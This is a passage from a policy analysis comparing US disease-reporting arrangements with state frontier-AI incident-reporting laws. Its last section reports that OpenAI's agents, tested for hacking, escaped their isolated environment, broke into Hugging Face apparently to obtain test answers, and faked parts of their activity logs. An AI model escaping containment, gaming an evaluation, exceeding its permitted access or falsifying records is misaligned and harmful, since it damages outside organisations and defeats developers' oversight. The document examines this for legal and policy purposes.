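An AI company can likewise change a model without renaming it. Incident reports should therefore give the model's version and the date of the incident as well as the product's name. Otherwise, responders could miss that a cluster of failures began with a particular update.

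Before EVALI, states had already defined another illness that they did not yet understand. After children with acute flaccid myelitis (AFM), a sudden weakness of the limbs, came to attention in 2014, CSTE's members approved a case definition for it. In 2018, health agencies were still trying to learn why some children developed the condition (CSTE 2018). CSTE's *Case Definition for AFM*, a proposal to revise the definition, listed identifying the cause as one of its purposes.

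### How states ordinarily agree

A task force drew up the EVALI definition for a single outbreak. For conditions that states expect to track every year, the CSTE has a slower procedure with roots in the early twentieth century. State health officers discussed disease surveillance with the Surgeon General at their first annual conference in 1903. By 1912 the states had a list of 15 diseases to report to him, five immediately by telegraph and ten monthly by letter. According to the CDC, it gave the states' chief epidemiologists the job of agreeing on the list in the 1950s and still funds the CSTE to do that work.

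States agree on a case definition through a position statement, a document that sets out how to find cases of a condition, how to classify them and what data to collect about each one. The process normally takes about a year.

1. In the spring, an epidemiologist who works for a state, local, tribal or territorial health authority submits the statement. CDC staff often help to write it. Subject experts review it, and other CSTE members comment online and in webinars.
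2. At the annual conference in June, the author presents the statement and members suggest changes to the wording. They then vote on it. CSTE's *Position Statements* describes a separate pair of votes on whether to make the condition nationally notifiable.
3. Representatives of the state and territorial health agencies take the final vote at the business meeting. In CSTE's *Position Statement Overview* (2023), this is the vote that turns a statement into CSTE policy.
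4. The CDC adopts the result, usually from the following January. For 2023, the CDC added five nationally notifiable conditions and revised the definitions of five existing ones, following votes in June 2022.
5. Each state decides whether to change its own law or regulations.

Members vote separately on a definition and on notifiability because they can want one without the other. If they approve only the definition, the condition comes under "standardized surveillance", and states that already track it should use the common criteria and share their data if the CDC asks. If they also make the condition nationally notifiable, they are saying that every state should require reports of it and send the data to the CDC. Members consider how severe and common the condition is, whether it spreads, whether it can be prevented and whether health officials need to act on it.

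States probably follow case definitions that do not bind them in good part because the people who vote on the definitions also have to collect the data. An epidemiologist who thinks a proposed question is too hard to answer can object before the vote, and a state that had a say in a definition has less reason to invent its own.

Federal paperwork can add to the delay. As CSTE (2016) noted in a statement on Zika virus, the CDC needs approval from the White House budget office before it may accept notifications of a new condition. The process was slow for alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to red meat that people can develop after a tick bite. CSTE members were commenting on a proposed definition in August 2020, a 2021 position statement placed the syndrome under standardized surveillance, and the CDC asked for permission to collect the data in April 2022. The wait may have done little harm for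 a chronic allergy, but a fast-moving threat needs a quicker process.

### The quick route for COVID-19

The CSTE used such a route for COVID-19 on 5 April 2020, when its executive board approved an interim position statement without waiting for the June conference. According to the CDC, the statement gave the country a standard case definition and added the disease to the national list. The definition covered infected people who had no symptoms. Otherwise, states that tested the same number of people could have reported very different totals, depending on whether they counted those without symptoms.

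Under CSTE rules, an interim statement from the board becomes void unless the members ratify it at their next business meeting. This lets a small group act in an emergency while giving the states as a whole a chance to review its decision.

The CSTE canceled its 2020 conference because of the pandemic, so the board extended the interim procedure to definitions that would normally have gone to members there. In August, CSTE (2020) gave members a little over two weeks to comment on three proposals, including the one on alpha-gal syndrome. The common definition specified how states should count COVID-19 cases, but not what other data they would send to federal agencies, which became a separate dispute.

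### What each state still decides

A CSTE vote does not change the law in any state, so some states still send the CDC nothing about valley fever, and the national total covers only the states that look for it. Adding a condition also costs money. According to the CDC's filing, the main burden is the initial programming of a state's computer system. A state that rarely sees a disease may decide that the work is not worthwhile.

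States that report a condition may also differ in what they send. Some notify the CDC only of certain types of case, so a disease that is equally common in two states can look more common in one of them. Reports may also lack details about patients. In the EVALI outbreak, the CDC had no information about what 24 percent of the hospitalised patients had vaped, partly because some patients refused interviews and some health departments lacked the staff to conduct them.

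Even so, keeping the definition separate from the law lets the CSTE and the CDC revise the criteria for counting cases without any legislature's approval, while each state's law or regulations still determine what a doctor must report. The AI reporting laws lack this advantage. California's SB 53 contains its own definition of a critical safety incident, so changing it takes an act of the legislature, and other states need not change their laws to match.

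States could get around this by agreeing on a second definition, used only to classify the incidents they receive and decide which to pass on. They could write it before anyone understood a new kind of failure and revise it within weeks, as they did with EVALI. It would not require developers to report anything that the statute leaves out. Doctors reported vaping injuries when the CDC asked them to, but developers may be less willing to volunteer reports because the incidents would involve their own products.

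## COVID-19 data and the limits of the CDC's power over states

The CDC cannot order a state to report a measles case. According to its *Public Health Data Authority*, the agency has "no general legal authority" to require data from states, territories, counties, cities or healthcare organisations.

The limits of the CDC's power over states cause few open disputes in ordinary years, because states notify the CDC anyway. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal officials wanted much more data than states normally send, including the names of people who had received a vaccine, and they wanted some of it daily. They obtained most of what they asked for, but they needed signed agreements, Medicare's payment rules and a temporary statute to get it.

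### What the Public Health Service Act allows

The states' power to require disease reports dates to the colonial period. *Tracking COVID-19* (Sekar and Napili, 2020) cites a 1741 Rhode Island law that made tavern keepers report patrons with contagious diseases. Legal scholars trace this power to the states' "police powers", their general authority to protect health and safety.

The CDC's powers come mainly from the Public Health Service Act. Most of its sections give powers to the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), who delegates them to the CDC.

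| Section | What it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 301 (42 U.S.C. 241) | Research and investigations into disease, and help for other authorities that do the same | States need not supply data |
| 306 (42 U.S.C. 242k) | Collecting national health statistics, including births and deaths | States supply their records voluntarily |
| 308(d) (42 U.S.C. 242m(d)) | Promising confidentiality to people and organisations that supply certain data | Protects data but cannot compel anyone to provide them |
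| 311 (42 U.S.C. 243) | Helping and advising states on disease control | The duty to help falls on the federal government |
| 317 (42 U.S.C. 247b) | Grants to states for preventive health programmes | A state can decline the money |
| 361 (42 U.S.C. 264) | Quarantine and other regulations to stop diseases entering the country or crossing state lines | The CDC does not treat it as a general power to collect data |

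The CDC's 2025 filing on the NNDSS cites section 301 as its authority for the system. That section authorises the Secretary to conduct research and to "encourage, cooperate with, and render assistance to" other public authorities. It therefore lets the CDC build a national surveillance system and invite states to use it. Section 311 (42 USC 243) is similar. It requires the Secretary to help states prevent communicable diseases, but does not require states to report those diseases to the Secretary.

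Section 361 comes closest to letting the CDC order states to report cases. The U.S. Code lets the federal government make any regulations it judges necessary to keep communicable diseases from spreading into the states. The CDC uses this power to quarantine travellers and to make airlines report sick passengers. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations to control communicable diseases*, state law remains in force unless it conflicts with federal action under the section. The CDC does not claim, in its account of its authority, that the section lets it require states to report cases, though a lawyer might argue that such a rule would also help to stop diseases spreading.

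Section 308(d) may be the most useful precedent for AI incidents. It covers identifiable information that the government collects for health statistics and related research. Officials may use the information only for the purpose for which it was supplied, unless the person or establishment it identifies agrees to another use. The CDC also offers formal assurances of confidentiality under this section for some sensitive projects, including HIV surveillance. The section protects establishments, such as hospitals, as well as people, which is relevant to AI because the sensitive identity in an incident report would often be a company's.

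### Grants as an inducement

The CDC has more influence over states through money than through law. Sekar and Napili report that about one-third of the CDC's grant awards in 2016 supported surveillance, mostly in state and local health departments. Congress can also create a surveillance system through the budget alone. It has funded the National Violent Death Reporting System for years, although no statute explicitly authorises the system.

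CDC's *Data Collection and Management* (2026), a policy issued on 14 July, sets conditions for everyone who receives the agency's money to collect public health data. If recipients fail to share data on time, the CDC may reduce or restrict their funding or end the award, and may count the failure against them when they next apply. Under the policy, states and others may provide data that the CDC has not paid for "on a voluntary basis".

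Health departments rely heavily on federal money, so this could give the CDC considerable leverage. But cutting a state's surveillance grant would leave it with fewer staff to collect the data the CDC wanted. And if an award does not specify a deadline, the policy gives the recipient up to 12 months after data collection ends, which may suit a research project but is too slow for an outbreak.

### Three ways to get data in a pandemic

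During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC relied on its usual voluntary notifications for case counts. Federal officials wanted something stronger than voluntary notification for three other kinds of data.

| Data | Lever | Who had to agree or comply | After the emergency ended in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination records | Agreement | States, territories and some cities | Most extended their agreements |
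| Hospital admissions and beds | Money, through Medicare and Medicaid | Hospitals | A shorter list of required data until April 2024 |
| Laboratory results | Temporary statute | Laboratories | The federal requirement ended |

### Vaccination records

Vaccination records caused the most controversy because the CDC wanted people's names and dates of birth. States already kept these details in their immunisation registries. With them, the CDC could match the records of someone who got a first dose in one state and a second in another, remove duplicates and follow the vaccines' safety and effectiveness.

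In the autumn of 2020 the CDC asked each jurisdiction to sign a data use agreement, a standing agreement on what data the jurisdiction would send and how federal agencies could use it. The agreements committed states to share personal information from their registries with the federal government for the first time, according to a New York Times report summarised in Health Law Daily's *CDC Requiring States To Submit Data On People Vaccinated Against COVID-19* (2020).

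The CDC circulated one template data agreement in October and a more restrictive one in November. Wyoming signed what appears to be the first version, CDC (2020), which began with a statement that it would describe the computer platforms that would carry the data. The CDC's *Jurisdiction Immunization and Vaccine Administration Data Agreement*, apparently the second version, began with state officials' main concerns, which were what data the CDC needed and who would have access to them.

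Under the second version, a state could send identifiable records to a federal clearinghouse, which would remove most identifying details before passing them to the CDC's analysts. A state whose laws prohibited this had to provide legal documentation. It could then send redacted records or, once the software was ready, use privacy-preserving record linkage. This technique turns a person's details into an irreversible code, so that computers can match two records without revealing a name.

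The agreement left ownership of the data with the state and let either side withdraw with 90 days' notice. If someone made a legal demand for the records, federal officials would try to warn the state before releasing them so it could object. The two sides would settle disputes by talking to each other. Under its terms, signing the agreement did not create "an obligation or commitment to transfer data".

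But several of the promises had exceptions. HHS and the CDC promised not to view or release identifiable records except as the agreement provided or "as may be allowed or required by applicable law". Authorised users could include staff and contractors of any federal agency working on the pandemic response. If a state withdrew, the federal government could keep an archived copy of the data it had already received.

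New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, objected that immigration authorities could use the records to find and deport people. He thought fear of this would discourage undocumented immigrants from getting vaccinated. Minnesota agreed to send vaccination data but refused to include names, addresses, zip codes, race or ethnicity, according to The Hill's *States push back on CDC demand for personal data*. The CDC denied that it would share the data with other agencies.

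New York and the federal government even disagreed about what the CDC had requested. In New York State's *Governor Cuomo Announces Federal Government Has Agreed Not to Collect Undocumented Identification* (2020), a transcript of remarks on 9 December, Cuomo claimed that the federal government had wanted Social Security, passport or driver's licence numbers. Two days earlier, the federal official in charge of the data system had told reporters that the government was not requesting Social Security or driver's licence numbers and that the only number it requested was a date of birth. Cuomo's main objection applied whichever account was correct, because immigration officers could find someone with just a name and address.

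On 9 December, Cuomo announced that the CDC had accepted changes to New York's agreement. The federal government would not collect information that identified undocumented people, according to AAFSC (2020), an Arab-American community organisation that had campaigned for the change with Cuomo's office and others. NYCLU (2020), the state's main civil liberties group, welcomed the new terms and said they went "a long way" to protect New Yorkers.

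By then, all but a few states had signed, most with only minor changes to the template. States that made larger changes tended to limit particular items, protect groups such as children and immigrants, or insist on sending only de-identified data or totals.

It is less clear how freely the states signed. NYCLU described the agreement as a requirement for federal vaccine distribution. If state officials believed their vaccine supply depended on signing, they had less choice than its text implied. Still, New York and Minnesota held out for different terms, which would have been harder if a federal statute had required the data.

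The episode also shows why an agreement needs to name the agencies that may receive the data and say how they may use it. State officials were much less worried about the CDC than about where the records might go next. Similarly, an AI developer might accept model testers reading its incident report but object to a prosecutor or a competitor's government customers reading it.

Because the agreements referred to the public health emergency, the CDC had to ask for extensions when the emergency ended. By 12 April 2023, 57 jurisdictions had agreed to keep reporting weekly, four planned to send data quarterly and three had not signed, according to CDC (2023). The agency warned that unless every jurisdiction reported, it would no longer have complete data on who was being vaccinated.

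### Hospital data

Early in the pandemic, federal officials deciding where to send supplies and staff needed to know which hospitals were running out of beds. Sekar and Napili found that no federal system existed for collecting this information. The administration first collected it through the CDC and later through a private company, TeleTracking. Critics complained that the change was abrupt, created more work for hospitals and might make the data less reliable.

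The federal government used its position as hospitals' largest customer to make them report COVID-19 data. In September 2020, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) published a rule making reporting a condition of participating in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. A hospital that failed to report could lose the right to treat patients under either programme.

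Few hospitals could survive exclusion from Medicare. The president of the American Hospital Association called the reporting rule "an overly heavy-handed approach" that could put patients' access to care at risk, according to AHA's *CMS Releases Interpretative Guidance on Mandatory COVID-19 Data Reporting for Hospitals* (2020). The association had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the risk to patients was real, and it would make regulators reluctant to exclude a hospital during a pandemic.

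The requirement could outlast the emergency because it did not depend on emergency powers. In August 2022, CMS finalised a rule that kept a shorter list of data mandatory until 30 April 2024. Hospital admissions then became the CDC's main measure of COVID-19 trends, partly because hospitals still had to report them.

The rule applied to hospitals rather than states, so the federal government could get data directly from hospitals whatever a state's own law required. This approach works only where the federal government pays the organisation that has the information and losing that money would hurt the organisation badly.

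### Laboratory results

Section 18115 of the CARES Act, the March 2020 relief package, authorised the HHS Secretary to require laboratories to report COVID-19 test results for as long as the public health emergency lasted. This federal duty to report did not replace the states' existing channels, and most laboratories continued to send their results to state health departments, which passed them to the CDC.

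Negative results were an important part of what the law added. State laws generally require laboratories to report people who have a disease, but the CDC also needs the number of negative results to calculate the percentage of tests that are positive. If cases double while the percentage stays the same, the increase may only mean that more people are getting tested.

The federal reporting requirement ended with the emergency on 11 May 2023. In its *COVID-19 Laboratory Reporting Requirements Update* (2023), the CDC advised laboratories that they might still have to report to their states. The CDC lost its main source of negative results and stopped calculating the transmission levels that hospitals had used to decide on precautions. It turned to a smaller network of laboratories to track the percentage of positive tests, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *End of COVID-19 Public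 Health Emergency Brings Changes to CDC Data Collection* (2023).

The CDC had also compiled a national weekly total of cases from state websites and from figures that states sent it, but it stopped publishing this total because some states were ending their counts. Iowa had already ended its count, according to KEYT's *The way the US government tracks Covid-19 is about to change*. Brendan Jackson, who led the CDC's COVID-19 response, explained that COVID-19 would stay on the national list but that each state would decide whether to share its numbers. The CDC would publish the figures it received without adding them up.

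A temporary statute was the quickest way to create a uniform reporting duty, and it caused less conflict with the states than the vaccination agreements did. Its weakness was that it ended on a fixed date, which forced the CDC to replace several of its measures at once while people were still catching COVID-19.

### The Core Data Use Agreement

The CDC has traditionally negotiated a separate agreement for each kind of data and each jurisdiction. As a result, the data it received during the pandemic from 64 states and territories, 3,000 counties and 574 tribes were inconsistent. According to the Sun Journal, Rochelle Walensky, who directed the agency until mid-2023, complained at a public forum that they came in "different ways, different times, different systems, different standardizations".

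In December 2023 the CDC adopted a plan to combine these agreements into a single Core Data Use Agreement. According to the CDC, common provisions on confidentiality, security, storage, routine uses and reporting apply to all the main kinds of data, while separate addenda cover terms specific to each kind, such as vaccination records or emergency department visits. If a state's law restricts one kind of data, the state can negotiate that addendum without reopening the rest.

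States have been slow to sign the common provisions. The CDC hoped that 15 percent of the 60 jurisdictions that send case notifications, or about nine, would sign by December 2024. *PHDS Progress Highlights*, a later CDC report on its data strategy, counts only seven. The CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* sets a target of ten health departments by the end of 2026, roughly what the agency had hoped to reach two years earlier.

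Despite the delay, the other jurisdictions can keep sending data under their old agreements, or without one, and the CDC plans to convert existing agreements into addenda as states sign. This may partly explain the delay, because a state that already shares data gains little from a long negotiation over new terms. State laws also differ in what they protect and whether they allow identifiable data to leave the state, and before officials accept a general agreement, they want to know which other federal agencies might see the data.

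States sharing AI incident reports would have no older agreements to convert. With only three states involved, they could start with a common text and use addenda for the differences between their laws. Agreeing on which federal agencies could use the reports would be harder, and the CDC's negotiations have met resistance on the same issue.

### Should the CDC have the power to require data?

The CDC wants Congress to give it "data authority", the legal power to require and coordinate public health reporting, so that it does not have to depend on agreements. Its main argument is that outbreaks spread across state borders, beyond any one state's authority. The agency also argues that health officials had to wait too long at the start of the pandemic for basic facts such as where cases were occurring and how many hospital beds were free.

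The CDC also argues that national rules would reduce paperwork. A hospital chain or laboratory that works in several states has to follow each state's reporting rules, and a single federal standard could replace some of them. States could also see more easily what was happening in neighboring states.

These are good arguments for common standards and faster data, but a legal power to require data from states would solve only some of the problems. Many of the COVID-19 case records that reached the CDC lacked details such as race, ethnicity or underlying illness. Often the health department did not have these details either, so a federal order could not have produced them. Before the pandemic, only 187 healthcare facilities could send case reports to state health departments electronically. By the time Walensky spoke at the forum, the number had grown to about 25,000, still only about one in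 five.

There is also evidence that reporting can spread widely without a legal duty. Pew's *State Public Health Data Reporting Policies and Practices Vary Widely* (2024) examined syndromic surveillance, in which health departments monitor emergency department visits for unusual symptom patterns. Only 13 jurisdictions required hospitals to take part, but participation was widespread across the country. Pew concluded that agencies could do more by helping healthcare providers report than by punishing those that did not. However, it interviewed only state officials, and hospitals might have given different reasons for taking part.

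Opponents of a federal mandate can also point to the dispute over vaccination records. If the CDC had been able to demand names and addresses, New York and Minnesota would have been much less able to protect their residents' privacy. A state forced to share data might also respond by leaving out every optional detail.

The Constitution may limit Congress's power to make states report cases to the CDC. Sekar and Napili advised Congress to consider its constitutional authority and the effect of stronger requirements on a long partnership with the states. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make state officers carry out a federal programme. The Court left open whether Congress could require states merely to provide information, so a law that made them notify the CDC of cases they had already recorded might survive a challenge. Requirements on private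 laboratories and hospitals, like those of 2020, largely avoid the question.

Congress has not given the CDC a general power to require data. The CDC's July 2026 policy still treats reporting as voluntary for data that states collect without federal funding. Congress has come closest with the CARES Act, which applied to laboratories, covered one disease and has expired.

### What states have shared in 2025 and 2026

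Relations between the CDC and many states have worsened since 2025, when 15 governors formed the Governors Public Health Alliance. The alliance's tasks include sharing data about health threats, according to CHBRP (2025), a research programme that advises California's legislature. Several north-eastern states set up a similar group. The governors' supporters blamed cuts to health programmes, a loss of expertise at the CDC and misleading federal advice on subjects such as vaccines, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Governors From 15 States and Territories Set Up Governors Public Health Alliance*.

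States have also begun to publish some disease data together without the CDC. CT by the Numbers' *Connecticut Joins National Initiative to Monitor Vaccine-Preventable Diseases* describes the U.S. Disease Tracker, which began with measles and two other vaccine-preventable diseases. The CSTE, whose specialists help the CDC maintain the federal system, created the tracker with the association of state health officials and Johns Hopkins University. The tracker provides an alternative to part of that system.

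The fear that federal agencies would use health data for immigration enforcement has also become more realistic. In 2025 the federal government tried to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement access to Medicaid data. The CDC did not collect those records, but a state official deciding whether to send identifiable records to one part of HHS will probably consider what another part has done.

Despite all this, no state appears to have stopped sending case notifications to the CDC in protest. The CDC still compiles national measles counts from state notifications, even during its dispute with the states over measles deaths. Some kinds of data sharing have grown. In 38 states, at least 90 percent of emergency departments now send visit data to the national syndromic surveillance programme. Fifteen jurisdictions share hospital bed numbers with the CDC in real time, and another 18 are preparing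 to do so.

These figures come from the CDC, which has an interest in reporting progress, and they count connections rather than measure what passes through them. They would not show whether a health department had started leaving optional questions blank or waiting longer before calling about a case. The core agreement's slow progress is not clear evidence of distrust either, because it began before the disputes of 2025. The agreement has only seven signatures even now, so the CDC must have missed its first target in December 2024.

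The federal government has made the clearest changes to the data. In April 2025, the CDC proposed revising or deleting 26 NNDSS questions to comply with a presidential order on "gender ideology". Eleven concerned mpox and eight concerned hepatitis. The agency asked to keep a question about birth sex for most sexually transmitted diseases because it needed consistent data. States can still ask the other questions for their own purposes, but the national records will contain less of the information they collect.

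Funding cuts could reduce the data the CDC receives, even from states that want to share it. In December 2025, Dallas County asked a federal court, in *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), to stop the government from ending grant programmes for pandemic preparedness, which the county said had paid for essential public health work. The motion gives only the county's side, but a health department that loses the staff who investigate cases will eventually have less data to send to the CDC.

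Notification has survived so far, probably because it is an old habit that takes states little effort and brings them help they still need. More than 75 percent of the CDC's funding goes to state and local health departments. AI incident reporting has neither the habit nor the funding to sustain it through a political dispute. All three states with frontier AI laws belong to the governors' alliance, so a federal agency seeking their incident reports would be asking states that have already organised to depend less on the federal government for public health.

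## Three state AI reporting laws and the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

California, New York and Illinois can pass on only the incidents they hear about, and which ones they hear about depends on their shared definition of a critical safety incident. In August 2026, a California official told legislators that this definition did not cover a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

### What the three laws require

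California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, after amendments that aligned some of its main definitions with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template.

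The table compares the reporting sections of California's SB 53 as enacted, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Same | Same |
| What counts | A critical safety incident, in four categories | Same | Same |
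| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
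| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law | Same, including after the office sends the report to another government body | Exempt from the state's public records law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Reporting begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Near misses | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same | Same |
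| Internal testing | Covered, except for deception in a test designed to elicit it | Same | Same |
| First public summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

Companies of any size have to report if they are frontier developers, meaning they have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two companies publicly known to have passed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown since, as developers have trained larger models.

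In New York and Illinois, the penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that hid an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under it. Both states will also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so their AI offices should depend less on federal grants than health departments do. This protects the offices from federal cuts, but it also leaves the federal government without its usual way of encouraging states to share data.

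The four categories of critical safety incident are nearly word for word the same in all three laws.

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
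4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". It does not count if the model does this in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

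Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has come to harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns, including limiting certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. New York and Illinois then adopted California's compromise, although Illinois restored the audit requirement.

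### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary published that month, calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use.

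Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company detected and shut down the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. Nobody was injured, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

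In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, provided more details. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

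OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but California did not require it to report the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

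California has since tried to get more information by other means. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2 October) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and the risks they pose. A subpoena can obtain far more than an incident report, but this one came more than two months after the public learned of the breach.

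### Why SB 53 did not require a report

In his published remark, Snow does not say which part of the definition he relied on, but the harm requirements rule out three of the four categories.

| Category | How the breach compares |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | No death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack is on the statute's list, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
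| Loss of control | OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Needs no injury, but the breach would have to meet every part of the definition |

It is less clear whether the breach fits the fourth category. Arnold and Llerena examined each part of the category in July and found them all uncertain. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to complete the task, because nothing published at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked activity logs that investigators described in August make deception much easier to argue. Snow had given his view to the legislature before those findings came out.

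The law's exception for evaluations covers deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena thought that the breach arguably fell outside the exception. Their reading fits the words better. A broader reading would let a developer avoid reporting almost anything that a model did during a test.

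The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. They reasoned that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, and that a breach with no injuries and little financial loss is far less severe than mass casualties. One could reply that the agents did two of the three things the statute lists as routes to catastrophe, since they carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control. But the statute doesn't define how large an increase in risk is "material", or what to compare it with. California's conclusion was therefore defensible, though not the only possible one.

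Disease reporting avoids much of this difficulty because a doctor need only suspect measles to report it, and the health department decides whether it counts as a case. Under SB 53, the developer has to decide whether an event meets the full definition before it has any duty to report, and its report must give "the reasons the incident qualifies". The developer therefore does the work of both the doctor and the health department, and it has an interest in what it decides. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need more information to tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public, and a report is meant to provide that information.

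SB 53 did not cover the breach. Mission Local reports that it also did not cover an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, or later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All of these incidents appear to fit the broader federal description of a control incident, which does not require anyone to be injured.

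### How New York's and Illinois's laws would treat the breach

Neither New York's law nor Illinois's was in force in July 2026, so no regulator has applied either to the breach. The analysis here is inferred from their wording.

Because the definition is the same, the breach would fall outside the first three categories in both states and raise the same doubts about the fourth. The shorter deadline does not affect whether the breach counts. If it had counted and OpenAI had discovered it by 21 July, OpenAI would have had to report it by 24 July in New York and Illinois and by 5 August in California.

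How each law defines the start of the reporting period could matter more. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until it finishes investigating. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test, or the developer's own determination that an incident has occurred. Under these tests, a company that found falsified logs would have less room to delay its report until it had established what its agents had done. But the duty to report would still depend on a reasonable belief that the event met every part of the definition, including the increase in catastrophic risk.

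New York's law is further limited to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. One of the models in the breach was unreleased, and if OpenAI had built and tested it entirely elsewhere, the company could argue that the law didn't require a report about it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be harder to exclude if New Yorkers were already using it.

New York may be able to clarify some of these points without going back to its legislature, because the law lets its new office make rules. A rule could help clarify what counts as deception, for example, but it could hardly remove the requirement for death or injury from the other categories. New York's office and the Illinois agency will also have to recommend any changes to their states' laws in their annual reports.

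### What California does with a report

Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services through an online portal run by the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The public can use the portal too, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a company in Hugging Face's position could report an attack without waiting for the developer. However, the office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

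The law also protects developers' employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company has failed to report an incident. These disclosures and reports from the public give California a partial equivalent of laboratory reporting, which alerts a health department even when a doctor forgets to report a case. They are a much weaker safeguard, because an employee has to risk their career to come forward, whereas laboratories report automatically. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, although the employee could also sue.

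An incident report needs to contain very little:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved internal use of a model.

The law does not specifically ask for the model's name or version, who was affected, or whether the incident is ongoing. The CDC, by comparison, requires 12 items in every disease record. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that a report on the Hugging Face breach could leave unanswered, such as how OpenAI detected the breach, how quickly it warned those affected, and whether it had seen similar incidents. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

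SB 53's reporting section sets no deadline for the state's review and does not explain what a review should involve. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand more information. The Institute for Law & AI also found that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour and would need specialised expertise to evaluate the incidents it received. Unlike a health department with a measles case, the office can do little more than read the report and decide whom to tell.

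Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. These summaries might mention a serious event that fell short of a critical safety incident. But the law requires a summary of "any" assessment and sets no minimum standard for assessments, which could tempt a company to assess less. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties tied to risk assessments can have this effect.

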